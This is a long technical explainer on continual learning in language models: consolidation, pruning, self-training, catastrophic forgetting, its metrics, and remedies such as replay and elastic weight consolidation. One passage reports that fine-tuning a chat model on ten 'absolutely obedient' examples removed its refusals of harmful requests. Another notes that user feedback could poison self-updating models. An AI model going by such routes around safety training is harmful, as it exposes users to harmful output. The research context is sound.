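# Self-consolidation, pruning and self-generated training in continually learning AI systems

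## What are offline consolidation, pruning and self-generated training?

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its knowledge is stored mostly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers normally stop adjusting them when they release the model. Praising a model's answer in a chat, for example, does not change its weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer. Continual learning is the attempt to remove this limit by building systems that learn from a stream of new experience while keeping what they learned before. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as losing proficiency on old tasks when learning new ones.

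Systems designed to learn continually tend to use some mix of three operations. Offline consolidation reorganises recent experience into a more lasting form while the system is not serving users. Pruning removes stored notes, weights or added modules to free space or reduce error. Self-generated training trains a model on examples, questions or notes that it wrote itself. Consolidation and pruning can act on the weights or on a written memory, which consists of notes, summaries or files that are stored outside the model and later given back to it as text. Self-generated training always changes the weights, though the training material may come from the written memory.

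### One fact in three places

Suppose an assistant handles billing for a small design studio. On Monday 5 October an employee tells it that one client, a hospital, now rejects any invoice without a purchase-order number on the first line.

At this point the fact exists only in the context, the text available to the model while it answers. The model gets the rest of the session's invoices right. The software also keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate numbers computed from the context so that the whole conversation need not be processed again for every new word. When the session ends, the software clears the context and the cache, and the weights have not changed. The operator may keep a log, but the model cannot use it on Tuesday unless something adds it to the new context. Anyone with the transcript can read the fact, and the user can undo it with one more message ("sorry, that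 was a different client").

Suppose the assistant also saves a line to a file: "Hospital: PO number on first line, from 5 October." Tuesday's session puts the fact back in the context by loading the file or searching it for relevant lines. According to Transformer, Claude, Anthropic's assistant, remembers users in roughly this way, with chat information kept in a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. The note outlasts the session, and the employee can open it and correct it by editing one line. However, the note doesn't help when the search misses it, and a badly worded note can mislead the assistant. If the assistant wrote "clients now require a PO number", it would apply the rule to every client, though somebody could still find the mistake by reading the file.

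Now suppose the developer trains the model on the new format. The model then keeps the fact across sessions without loading a file. But training stores the fact as slight changes to a very large number of weights, so nobody can open the model and find the sentence. The employee can ask for a hospital invoice and check it, but that doesn't show whether the school's invoices have changed too. The update is also hard to undo precisely. The developer can roll back to an earlier saved version, which loses whatever else the model has learned since, or train it again on a correction, which may have side effects of its own. And if other firms use the same model, they also get the version trained on the hospital's rule.

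### How training puts a fact into the weights

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. For the studio, these would be requests paired with correct hospital invoices. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct text slightly more probable.

Reinforcement learning can train a model without examples of correct text. The model drafts several invoices, a checker scores each one (1 if the number is on the first line, 0 if not), and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers apply it in large batches before release.

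In distillation, one model, the student, learns to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The two can be the same model given different contexts. For example, a developer can give the teacher a request with the hospital note in its context, give the student the same request without the note, and train the student until its drafts match the teacher's. If this works, the student responds as though the note were in its context. This makes distillation a natural way to move knowledge from a context into weights.

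A low-rank module is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the rest of the model stays fixed. Networks hold their weights in large grids, and a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. A module of rank 8 adds two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original. Training therefore adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4 per cent as many. An article in Transformer likens such a module to a sticky note in a cookbook and compares its size to that of a short phone video. The method suits small changes; the article adds that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of sticky notes. The developer can also detach the module and get the old model back exactly.

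### The cycle

By Friday the assistant's memory file holds four notes about the hospital: Monday's rule, a Wednesday note that the hospital returned an invoice because the PO number was in the footer, a Thursday note that the number changes every quarter, and a March note that the date comes first. On Friday night, while nobody is using the system, a consolidation job reads all four and writes one entry: PO number first, date second, check the number each quarter. Pruning then deletes the March note, which is now wrong, and perhaps the three newer notes, since the entry covers them.

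The next step is self-generated training. The model uses the new entry to write a couple of hundred practice requests with matching invoices, and the developer trains the model, or a low-rank module, on them. A careful developer also includes invoices for other clients so that the model keeps practicing the old formats. Mixing old examples into new training is called replay. On Monday the updated assistant goes back to work and starts recording again.

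The full cycle is use, record, consolidate, prune, train, and then use again, though many systems run only part of it. A product that relies on written memory stops after pruning. A design that works directly on weights may skip written notes, and consolidating and training can then be one step.

In systems that run the whole cycle, each stage works on the previous stage's output, so a small early error can carry through without any later stage obviously malfunctioning. Suppose the consolidation job drops the word "hospital" and writes a rule for all clients. The practice invoices then follow the wrong rule, and training puts it into the weights. Friday's pruning may have deleted the notes that would have exposed the mistake.

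### Origins in theories of memory and sleep

The idea of a fast store that gradually trains a slow one comes largely from neuroscience. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) addresses why damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares remote ones. In two rat experiments that it reviews, damage within a day of learning left the animals performing at chance, while later damage did much less harm. Fading cannot explain this, because the older memories survived the damage better. The form or location of the memory must have changed in the meantime.

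In their account, the hippocampal system quickly stores an episode as a compressed summary, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes only slightly with each experience. During rehearsal, rest and sleep, the hippocampal system reinstates the stored pattern in the neocortex, and in that sense they call it "the teacher of the neocortical processing system". Each reinstatement shifts neocortical connections a little further, until the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

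One argument for a slow learner came from artificial neural networks, which learn the structure shared by many items if training on each item is gradual and interleaved with training on the others. Replay in AI systems has the same rationale.

In one of their examples, someone watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon during a family party. If the memory is later reinstated in many different settings, without the party, the neocortex can preserve Armstrong's words but no reliable memory of where the person heard them. Similarly, a model that has absorbed the hospital's rule may produce the right invoice format without retaining any trace of who asked for it or when.

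The synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which Tononi and Cirelli (2012) restate and defend in *Time to Be SHY?*, is a looser biological precedent for pruning. Under this hypothesis, learning while awake strengthens the connections between neurons (synapses) on balance. Stronger synapses use more energy, take up more space, make important signals harder to pick out and leave less capacity for further learning. Sleep brings the total strength back down and may remove some synapses. In *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)*, Nere, Hashmi and colleagues (2013) simulated a competitive version, in which sleep weakens synapses that are seldom active and fit poorly with the network's other memories. This selective weakening is probably the closest biological counterpart to deciding which notes to delete.

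The hypothesis remains in dispute. *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* (Frank, 2012) accepted that sleep promotes plasticity but regarded the cellular mechanisms as much more mysterious. Tononi and Cirelli replied that their hypothesis concerns what sleep is for, regardless of the mechanism. They conceded that there was only limited and indirect evidence for one corollary, that slow brain waves help to cause the weakening of synapses. A later review, *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep*, still presented evidence both for and against the hypothesis.

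So AI researchers who speak of "sleep" are borrowing from unsettled science, and in several places the comparison is only an analogy. Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It's About to Put Models to Sleep* notes that models do not literally need sleep; the useful part of the metaphor is a separate phase between taking in information and changing in response to it. An operator can run that phase every hour, skip it entirely, or run it on a second copy of the model while the first keeps serving users. A large weight in an ordinary network uses no more energy or disk space than a small one, so much of the biological case for nightly downscaling does not carry over. Tidying a file of notes resembles the brain theory even less, because it leaves the weights, which are the slow store, unchanged.

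Of the terms AI research borrows from the study of sleep, "dreaming" has the weakest support. In *Recurring memory reactivation*, Paller (2024) concludes that the human brain reactivates memories during sleep and that this changes how it stores them, but he finds no convincing evidence that dreams play a role. He adds that some researchers reject offline consolidation as an explanation and think sleep helps memory only by reducing interference from new experience.

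### Practice in late 2026

Commercial products already consolidate written memory. OpenAI's June 2026 "Dreaming" update to ChatGPT synthesises a user's memories in the background. Turing Post classes it as system-side memory that has no bearing on whether models can learn through their weights.

Consolidation into weights is mostly at the research stage. The best-known proposal, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), comes largely from Google. After Google publicised the work on 27 October, Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* still used the phrase "if this design ships".

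A preprint of 16 November suggests that this work is still at an early stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, with the usual training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Eight reported sessions produced three submitted edits, and every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The newspaper found no independent replication. These results fall short of an assistant that absorbs a client's preferences overnight. They also fit poorly with the prediction of Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

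Some specialised models are exceptions. Datawizz (2026) sells a service that turns usage into training data. An employee's edit to a suggested reply becomes a preference signal, a reopened support ticket counts as a bad outcome, and a retrained model must pass tests against current traffic before release. This description comes from the vendor's own press release, which gives no measured results. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) covers a continual-learning feature from MVTec Software for machine vision in factories. Both are narrower tasks than updating a general assistant that millions of people share.

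### Whether weight updates are necessary

Some researchers doubt that assistants will need weight updates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out their case, before arguing against it, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A new employee is often said to take six months to become useful, and these researchers argue that if a context could hold six months of work, the model would learn the job there without weight updates. On their view, models learn very inefficiently during training, but that training happens once and serves billions of sessions, and models keep getting better at learning within a session. Several models already accept one to two million tokens (words or fragments of words). Two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to the publication Transformer.

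Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, leans this way. According to Stellar Moments, a site that summarised his interview with Patel, he thinks broad training plus million-token contexts may already be enough, and treats context length as an engineering problem. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to yield something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims only that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually, so weight updates could still be well worth having.

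Patel objects that a cache growing with every user and every month does not scale. He adds that human learning compresses experience, which he thinks helps people generalise, whereas a context keeps everything in raw detail. Amodei has remarked that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it serves long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks does not automatically extend to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He also estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, which does little to improve the model even though it reveals what users want and where the model fails.

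In his best-known illustration, from another Dwarkesh Podcast monologue, a beginner tries to play the saxophone, fails and writes notes on what went wrong. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and then tries. The example is persuasive about notes but less so about long contexts, because the second student gets a summary, while the optimists propose keeping the entire record. Neither side has settled the empirical question of whether a model could acquire a skill from a complete six-month record, without practice that changes its weights.

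For something like the invoice rule, the sceptics of weight updates have the stronger argument. The whole fact fits in one sentence, so a note can supply it with very little overhead. Dwarkesh Patel complained that a model picks up his writing preferences halfway through a session and loses them when the session ends. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, called this a "Skill Issue", arguing that people could put far more work into the tools around the model.

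Some designs fall between these options. Lee, McLeish and colleagues' *Language Models Need Sleep* (not the Google paper of the same title) studies a model that periodically converts its recent context into "fast weights", a part of the network that keeps changing after training, and then clears the cache.

Patel's point about wasted experience is harder to answer with longer contexts, however cheap they become. The studio's context helps only the studio. What a thousand firms teach their assistants improves the developer's next model only if some of that experience is used in training. But shared weights also carry bad lessons from one customer to another. Transformer counts frozen weights as an advantage for now, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on everyone's feedback.

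## Why does learning something new erase what a model knew?

A neural network stores many facts and skills in the same weights, so a training step that corrects one answer usually changes others too. Researchers call this interference, and it can occur even in a model with only two weights.

### Interference in a model with two weights

The model takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2.

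Task A requires the output 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose the model has learned this with the weights (1, 1). Task B requires the output 3 for the input (1, 0). With its current weights, the model outputs 1 on task B, which is 2 too low.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. In task B the second input is zero, so changing w2 would not affect the answer. Training therefore raises w1 from 1 to 3 and leaves w2 at 1. The model now gets B right, but its answer on A has gone from 2 to 4.

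The model could have fit both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) give 3 − 1 = 2 on A and 3 on B. To reach them, training would have to lower w2, and only an error on A could cause that. Partway through, when the weights are (1.2, 1), the answer on A is 2.2 instead of 2. A's gradient would now lower both weights while B's still raises w1, but training on B alone never computes A's gradient. Replay brings that gradient back into training, while weight-protection methods limit changes to the weights that A depends on.

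Each training step on B shifts the answer on A in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For (1, 1) and (1, 0), the overlap is 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. If B's input were (1, −1), with the same target of 3, the overlap would be zero. Training would then move the weights to (2.5, −0.5), which solves B and still gives 2 on A. In a network with many layers, the overlap that matters is between internal representations of the inputs, so two tasks can interfere even if they look unrelated to a person.

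McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989 in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. Language models still have it, even though they are far larger than the networks of that period.

### When capacity is the limit

Suppose the two-weight model must also learn a third task, with input (0, 1) and target 0. Only the weights (3, −1) solve both tasks A and B, and with those weights the model outputs −1 on the new task. No pair of weights solves all three, so even perfect training would leave an error on at least one task.

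Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for this limit in small language models in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They cite estimates that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, or at most 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million weights. They trained one model of that size on 20 tokens of text per weight and another on 17,000, then trained both further on Spanish. During the Spanish training, they penalised any change in each model's predictions on text it had generated itself. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other.

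Limited capacity is probably not the usual cause of forgetting, though. In the same experiments, models with spare capacity also forgot when nothing in the training held their old predictions in place, and adding that constraint helped more than making the model larger. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered. With smaller steps, models forgot less but needed more steps to learn the new material. The capacity limit is most relevant when developers train a small model for a very long time to get one that is cheap to run. Marek and colleagues mention training runs of up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

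### Measuring forgetting

Researchers usually test a model on every task after each stage of training. The table below shows invented results of such tests for the design studio's assistant as it learns three clients' invoice formats in turn. Each figure is the percentage of test invoices that the assistant gets right.

| After training on | Hospital | School | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 80 | 35 | 30 |
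| School | 86 | 90 | 41 |
| Museum | 62 | 84 | 88 |

Reading down a column gives one task's accuracy after each stage. Hospital accuracy goes from 80 to 86 to 62.

A common summary is backward transfer, which *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) defines as the influence of learning one task on performance at an earlier one. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and there are T tasks, then

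BWT = [1/(T − 1)] · Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j from 1 to T − 1.

The measure is the average change in each task's score from just after the model learned it to the end of training, excluding the last task. Here that is [(62 − 80) + (84 − 90)] / 2 = −12 points. A negative number means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training helped with earlier tasks.

Backward transfer understates the drop in the hospital column, because training on the school's format raised the score to 86 before it fell to 62. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) defines average forgetting as the mean drop from each task's best earlier score to its final score, which here is [(86 − 62) + (90 − 84)] / 2 = 15 points.

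Nobody can list everything a general language model can do, so researchers measure forgetting on a few benchmarks, and their choice of benchmarks affects what they find. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered scores for general capabilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. In one of its examples, a model's maths correctness rose from 40.6 to 65.0 per cent, but the model stopped following instructions about format, a loss that a test of maths correctness alone would have missed.

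### Distance from the original model

The amount of forgetting also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed examples of correct answers. For the maths and science tasks, other AI models had written the examples.

The researchers used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion weights, and trained it separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. To compare the two methods fairly, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between new and old skills. They measured old skills with six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, scores on these benchmarks barely moved as the model improved at the new task. With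 supervised fine-tuning they fell, most sharply in the maths experiment, where even small gains in maths came with large losses on the benchmarks.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far each method moves the model's answers. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. With π0 as the original model and π as the trained one, the divergence for a prompt x is

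KL(π0 ‖ π) = Σ π0(y|x) · log[π0(y|x) / π(y|x)],

with the sum running over possible answers y. They averaged this over prompts from the new task. Identical models have a divergence of zero. Suppose the studio's model uses two equally acceptable invoice layouts half the time each, and training makes it use one of them 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, although the invoices are no more correct than before.

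Training language models hundreds of times is expensive, so the researchers tested the idea on a small image network. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an even image, so the network had many equally good ways to respond. A curve fitted to KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34 per cent for the summed size of the weight changes and about 55 per cent for changes in the network's internal activity. For the language models, the KL divergence fit accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

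Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it uses on-policy data, meaning examples sampled from the current model. It raises the probability of some of the answers the model already gives, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards answers from an outside source. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and it behaved much like ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from outside behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the digit experiment, they also calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so low forgetting does not depend on using rewards.

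Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Models trained on correct answers they had written before training began still forgot considerably more than models trained with reinforcement learning. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. An overnight job that writes all its practice invoices in advance may therefore lose much of the benefit of training on the model's own words.

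Theory partly explains why training on correct examples can still do harm. In the simplified classifier that *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses, supervised fine-tuning also fits preferences among equally correct answers, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong ones. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats old and new behaviour as two parts of a probability distribution and proves that, in this model, the best solution to a reinforcement-learning objective preserves the old part's proper share. These results depend on the set-up. When Chen and colleagues simulated a learner that could represent only one cluster of answers at a time, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised fine-tuning.

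*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge. Luo, Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier tests were too easy, because models might already have seen the older datasets in pretraining. So they trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent image tasks, including navigation and financial charts, one after another. With supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy fell from 62.8 per cent, measured just after training on each task, to 40.3 per cent at the end of the sequence. It fell from 59.3 to 48.5 per cent with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Shenfeld and colleagues used for their language models, and from 70.1 to 55.9 per cent with another algorithm, GSPO.

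These losses are substantial, but only about half to two-thirds as large as those under supervised fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues are also promoting their own method, which ended at 67.3 per cent. They also describe *RL's Razor* as partly crediting an explicit penalty on KL divergence, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one.

Their theoretical objection is stronger. Forgetting depends on how much the model's answers to old prompts change, so divergence on new prompts is a good proxy only if old and new prompts are sufficiently alike. The two-weight model supports this. Training on the input (1, 0) moved the answers on both the new task and A by 2, while training on (1, −1) moved the answer on the new task by 3 and didn't change the answer on A.

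Other evidence on KL divergence as a proxy for forgetting is mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between the two on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on a biomedical dataset. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so the negative ones are weak evidence against the proxy. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness both declined as divergence grew, and that they declined less in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues found no such benefit from size in supervised fine-tuning of models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

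It now seems fairly well established that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, at least in models of moderate size. It is much less clear that a developer could use KL divergence on new material to predict how much a particular update will erase. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt old knowledge, and they don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

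### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

All these studies score a model's answers. A wrong answer may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that it no longer produces it when asked. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish the two.

One experiment used 200,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university and three other attributes. A new model trained on statements about 100,000 of them and then learned to answer questions about the same people. When it next trained on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to around 10 per cent within 150 training steps.

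The researchers then took saved versions of the model from throughout the training, gave each a short refresher on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to almost 100 per cent for versions from the first 150 steps, and to 96 per cent for the version at the end of training. The refresher did not contain the answers to the test questions, so it could not have restored those facts if the model had lost them. Zheng and colleagues call this recoverable drop in accuracy "spurious forgetting". In their account, the early steps undo the model's "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question.

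Something similar happened with safety training. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that encouraged it to adopt an absolutely obedient persona reduced its score for resisting harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues found that much of the disruption occurred in the network's lowest layers, which process the input first. Freezing some of these layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent. That is a large gain from a simple change, but still far below what the refresher test showed the model had retained.

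*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed mechanism. The study also used invented biographies, but the new facts took their answers from a pool that one group of old facts never used. For example, the old group might come from one set of cities and all the new people from another. As the model trained on the new facts, its recall of the old group collapsed. Recall then partly recovered, even though the training included no old examples, before slowly declining again.

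The explanation is again overlap, as in the two-weight model. Questions about hometowns resemble one another, so their internal representations share a component. Early in training, every new fact pushes the model in the same direction along this component, towards the new set of cities. The old facts all move too, keeping their positions relative to one another, and the model now favors the wrong cities for them.

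The later recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each internal representation to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the details that distinguish one person from another. Once the model has learned those details for the new people, the shift starts to hurt its answers about them too, so training reverses it and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact slowly build up and do lasting damage, which is the more serious concern for a system that is updated many times.

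When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text, old knowledge recovered on its own when the new facts were arbitrary details about invented people, but not when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. Even then, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Palit and colleagues caution that they tested only one pretrained model and that the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways.

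Psychologists in the 1960s already distinguished what a person has stored in memory from what they can retrieve. Harvey and Stone reported in *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1996) that a neural network could recover forgotten associations by learning unrelated ones.

The hospital rejects the studio's invoice whether the model's knowledge is hidden or lost, but the repair differs. If a few old invoices from some clients also bring back the formats of clients who were not in that batch, the developer doesn't need to teach everything again.

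### Loss of plasticity

A network that learns many tasks in sequence can also become worse at learning new ones. This problem, called loss of plasticity, is separate from forgetting. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2023), a preprint, demonstrated it using a series of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Standard deep-learning methods could lose plasticity severely over the series. Dohare and colleagues published their main account in *Nature* in 2024.

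The two-weight model cannot show this because it is linear, and *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) explains that linear models appear to keep their ability to learn. Whenever the two-weight model gets task A wrong, the error produces a correction, whatever the weights are. But many units (the artificial neurons of a network) replace any negative result with zero, and this is one simple way a unit can stop learning. If the two-weight model did the same, weights of (−1, −1) would give a sum of −2 on task A and an output of 0. Small changes to the weights would leave the output at 0, so the gradient would also be zero and training could not fix the error.

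Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, uses ordinary gradient descent but also resets selected units to fresh starting values throughout training so that they can learn again. The preprint reports that this solved the problem in its supervised experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement-learning test. Resetting a unit also discards what it had learned, so the units must be selected carefully, and the method does not by itself prevent forgetting. An experiment on image classification also doesn't establish how quickly a large language model would lose plasticity under regular updates.

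In the invoice table, forgetting appears as scores that drop as you read down a column. To look for loss of plasticity, a developer would compare each score straight after training (80, 90 and 88) with that of a separate model trained only on that task. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) measures forward transfer this way. If a separate model reached 97 per cent on the museum's invoices, the assistant's 88 would be a warning sign but not proof, because a method that protects old knowledge can also hold back new learning, as a strong penalty did in Marek and colleagues' heavily trained models.

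## How can recent experience be moved into a model's weights without overwriting old knowledge?

In the two-weight model, the weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, but training on task B alone ends at (3, 1), where the answer on task A is off by 2. Continual-learning methods try to learn B without causing this error on A. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups most of them by whether they revisit old data, limit changes to important weights, or add capacity for new skills. Distillation can be used in any of these groups because it provides a training signal without specifying which weights may change.

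### Replay

Suppose replay mixes task A back into the training on B, and each step moves the two weights by a tenth of the combined gradient. In the first step only B has an error, so w1 rises from 1 to 1.2, which raises the answer on A to 2.2. From then on, A's gradient lowers both weights while B's raises w1. The answer on A still rises to 2.58 at the eighth step before it starts to fall. After 100 steps the weights are about (2.97, −0.95), close to the joint solution. Testing the model early in this update would show forgetting that more training on the same mixture removes.

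But someone has to keep the old examples. The studio may have deleted a former client's invoices, and a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually doesn't have the original training data. In 1995 the psychologist Anthony Robins proposed a way around this, which he named pseudorehearsal. Before the new training, the developer feeds random inputs to the old network, records its outputs, and uses these input-output pairs in place of the missing examples.

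Random inputs can be poor substitutes for old data, though. For the input (0, 1), the old two-weight model outputs 1. Training on that pair together with B ends at (3, 1), the same weights as training on B alone. For the input (1, 0), the old model also outputs 1, but B requires 3 for the same input, so training on both leaves w1 at 2, which fits neither. An input like (2, 2) protects A because it resembles A's own input. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017), Shin and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate realistic old inputs, which the old model then labelled.

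A language model can do both jobs because it generates text and assigns probabilities to it. Marek and colleagues used this when they penalized changes in a model's predictions on text it had generated itself. The penalty protects only knowledge that appears in the generated text, which may never include, for example, an invoice format for one small client.

UC San Diego's *Sleep Derived How Artificial Neural Networks Can Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that needed no stored examples either. Maxim Bazhenov and colleagues gave networks an offline phase with noisy input and a Hebbian learning rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Old patterns reappeared spontaneously, and the networks recovered tasks they had forgotten. Since the noise contained no information about those tasks, the networks must have kept some information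 about them in their weights, as Zheng and colleagues later found in language models.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (w_i − w*_i)².

Here L_B is the error on the new task, w*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i estimates the weight's importance using the Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability the model gives to outputs on the old task. A weight that hardly affects those outputs gets a small F_i and can change freely.

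In the two-weight model, with the usual assumption of random errors of unit size, F_i is just the square of the input to that weight. Task A's input is (1, 1), so both weights have an importance of 1. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss for B, training minimises

½(w1 − 3)² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)².

Task B pulls w1 towards 3 and the penalty pulls it back towards 1 with equal strength, so w1 stops at 2. Nothing pulls w2 away from 1, so the result is (2, 1), which gives 3 on task A and 2 on task B. Both answers are wrong by 1, even though there is a solution that gets both tasks exactly right.

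The penalty fails here because it treats the weights separately. Task A's answer depends only on their sum, so raising w1 by 2 and lowering w2 by 2 would not change it, but the formula still penalizes both changes. The total is 4 at (3, −1) and only 1 at (2, 1), so training moves the weights toward (2, 1), which is wrong on both tasks.

Changing λ doesn't reduce the total error. The error on A is 2/(1 + λ) and the error on B is 2λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 2. With λ = 3, for instance, the error is 0.5 on A and 1.5 on B.

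The full Fisher information also records how pairs of weights act together. For task A, it turns the penalty into ½ · [(w1 − 1) + (w2 − 1)]², which is zero at (3, −1), so training would reach the joint solution. But it needs an entry for every pair of weights, or about 9 billion billion entries for a model with 3 billion weights, so developers keep only the diagonal, the entries for single weights. This approximation does the least harm when the old and new tasks depend on mostly different weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported less forgetting on sequences of digit-recognition tasks and Atari games. Their results show that the diagonal form can be useful, but not that it suits a language model whose facts depend on so many of the same weights.

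### Changing only a few weights

Suppose the two-weight model gets a third weight, w3, which starts at zero and whose input is 1 on task B and 0 on task A. If training changes only w3, the weights end at (1, 1, 2). The answer on B is 1 + 2 = 3, and the answer on A is still 2. Learning B therefore doesn't interfere with A, provided that the third input is set correctly for each task. If the assistant doesn't recognise that a request comes from the hospital, the input stays at 0 and the assistant uses the old format.

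Lin and colleagues' *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) applies this idea to a model with memory layers. A memory layer is a large table of slots, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. But the model uses some slots for nearly everything it writes, so changing every slot used for a new fact would still damage old knowledge.

The method finds safer slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that gives high scores to words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. A slot's score is its share of all slot uses on the new text, multiplied by log(1/f), where f is the fraction of ordinary-text batches that use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 4 per cent of uses on the hospital's invoices but appears in every batch of ordinary text. Its score is 0.04 × log(1) = 0. Another slot accounts for 2 per cent of uses and appears in one batch in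 a hundred, so it scores 0.02 × log(100), or about 0.09, and is the one of the two that training changes.

The paper measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. After training on new facts, the score fell by 89 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with a low-rank module and 11 per cent with sparse memory finetuning. Sparse memory finetuning learned as much of the new material as the other two methods. The low-rank module can be detached, but that doesn't help someone who needs the old and new knowledge at the same time.

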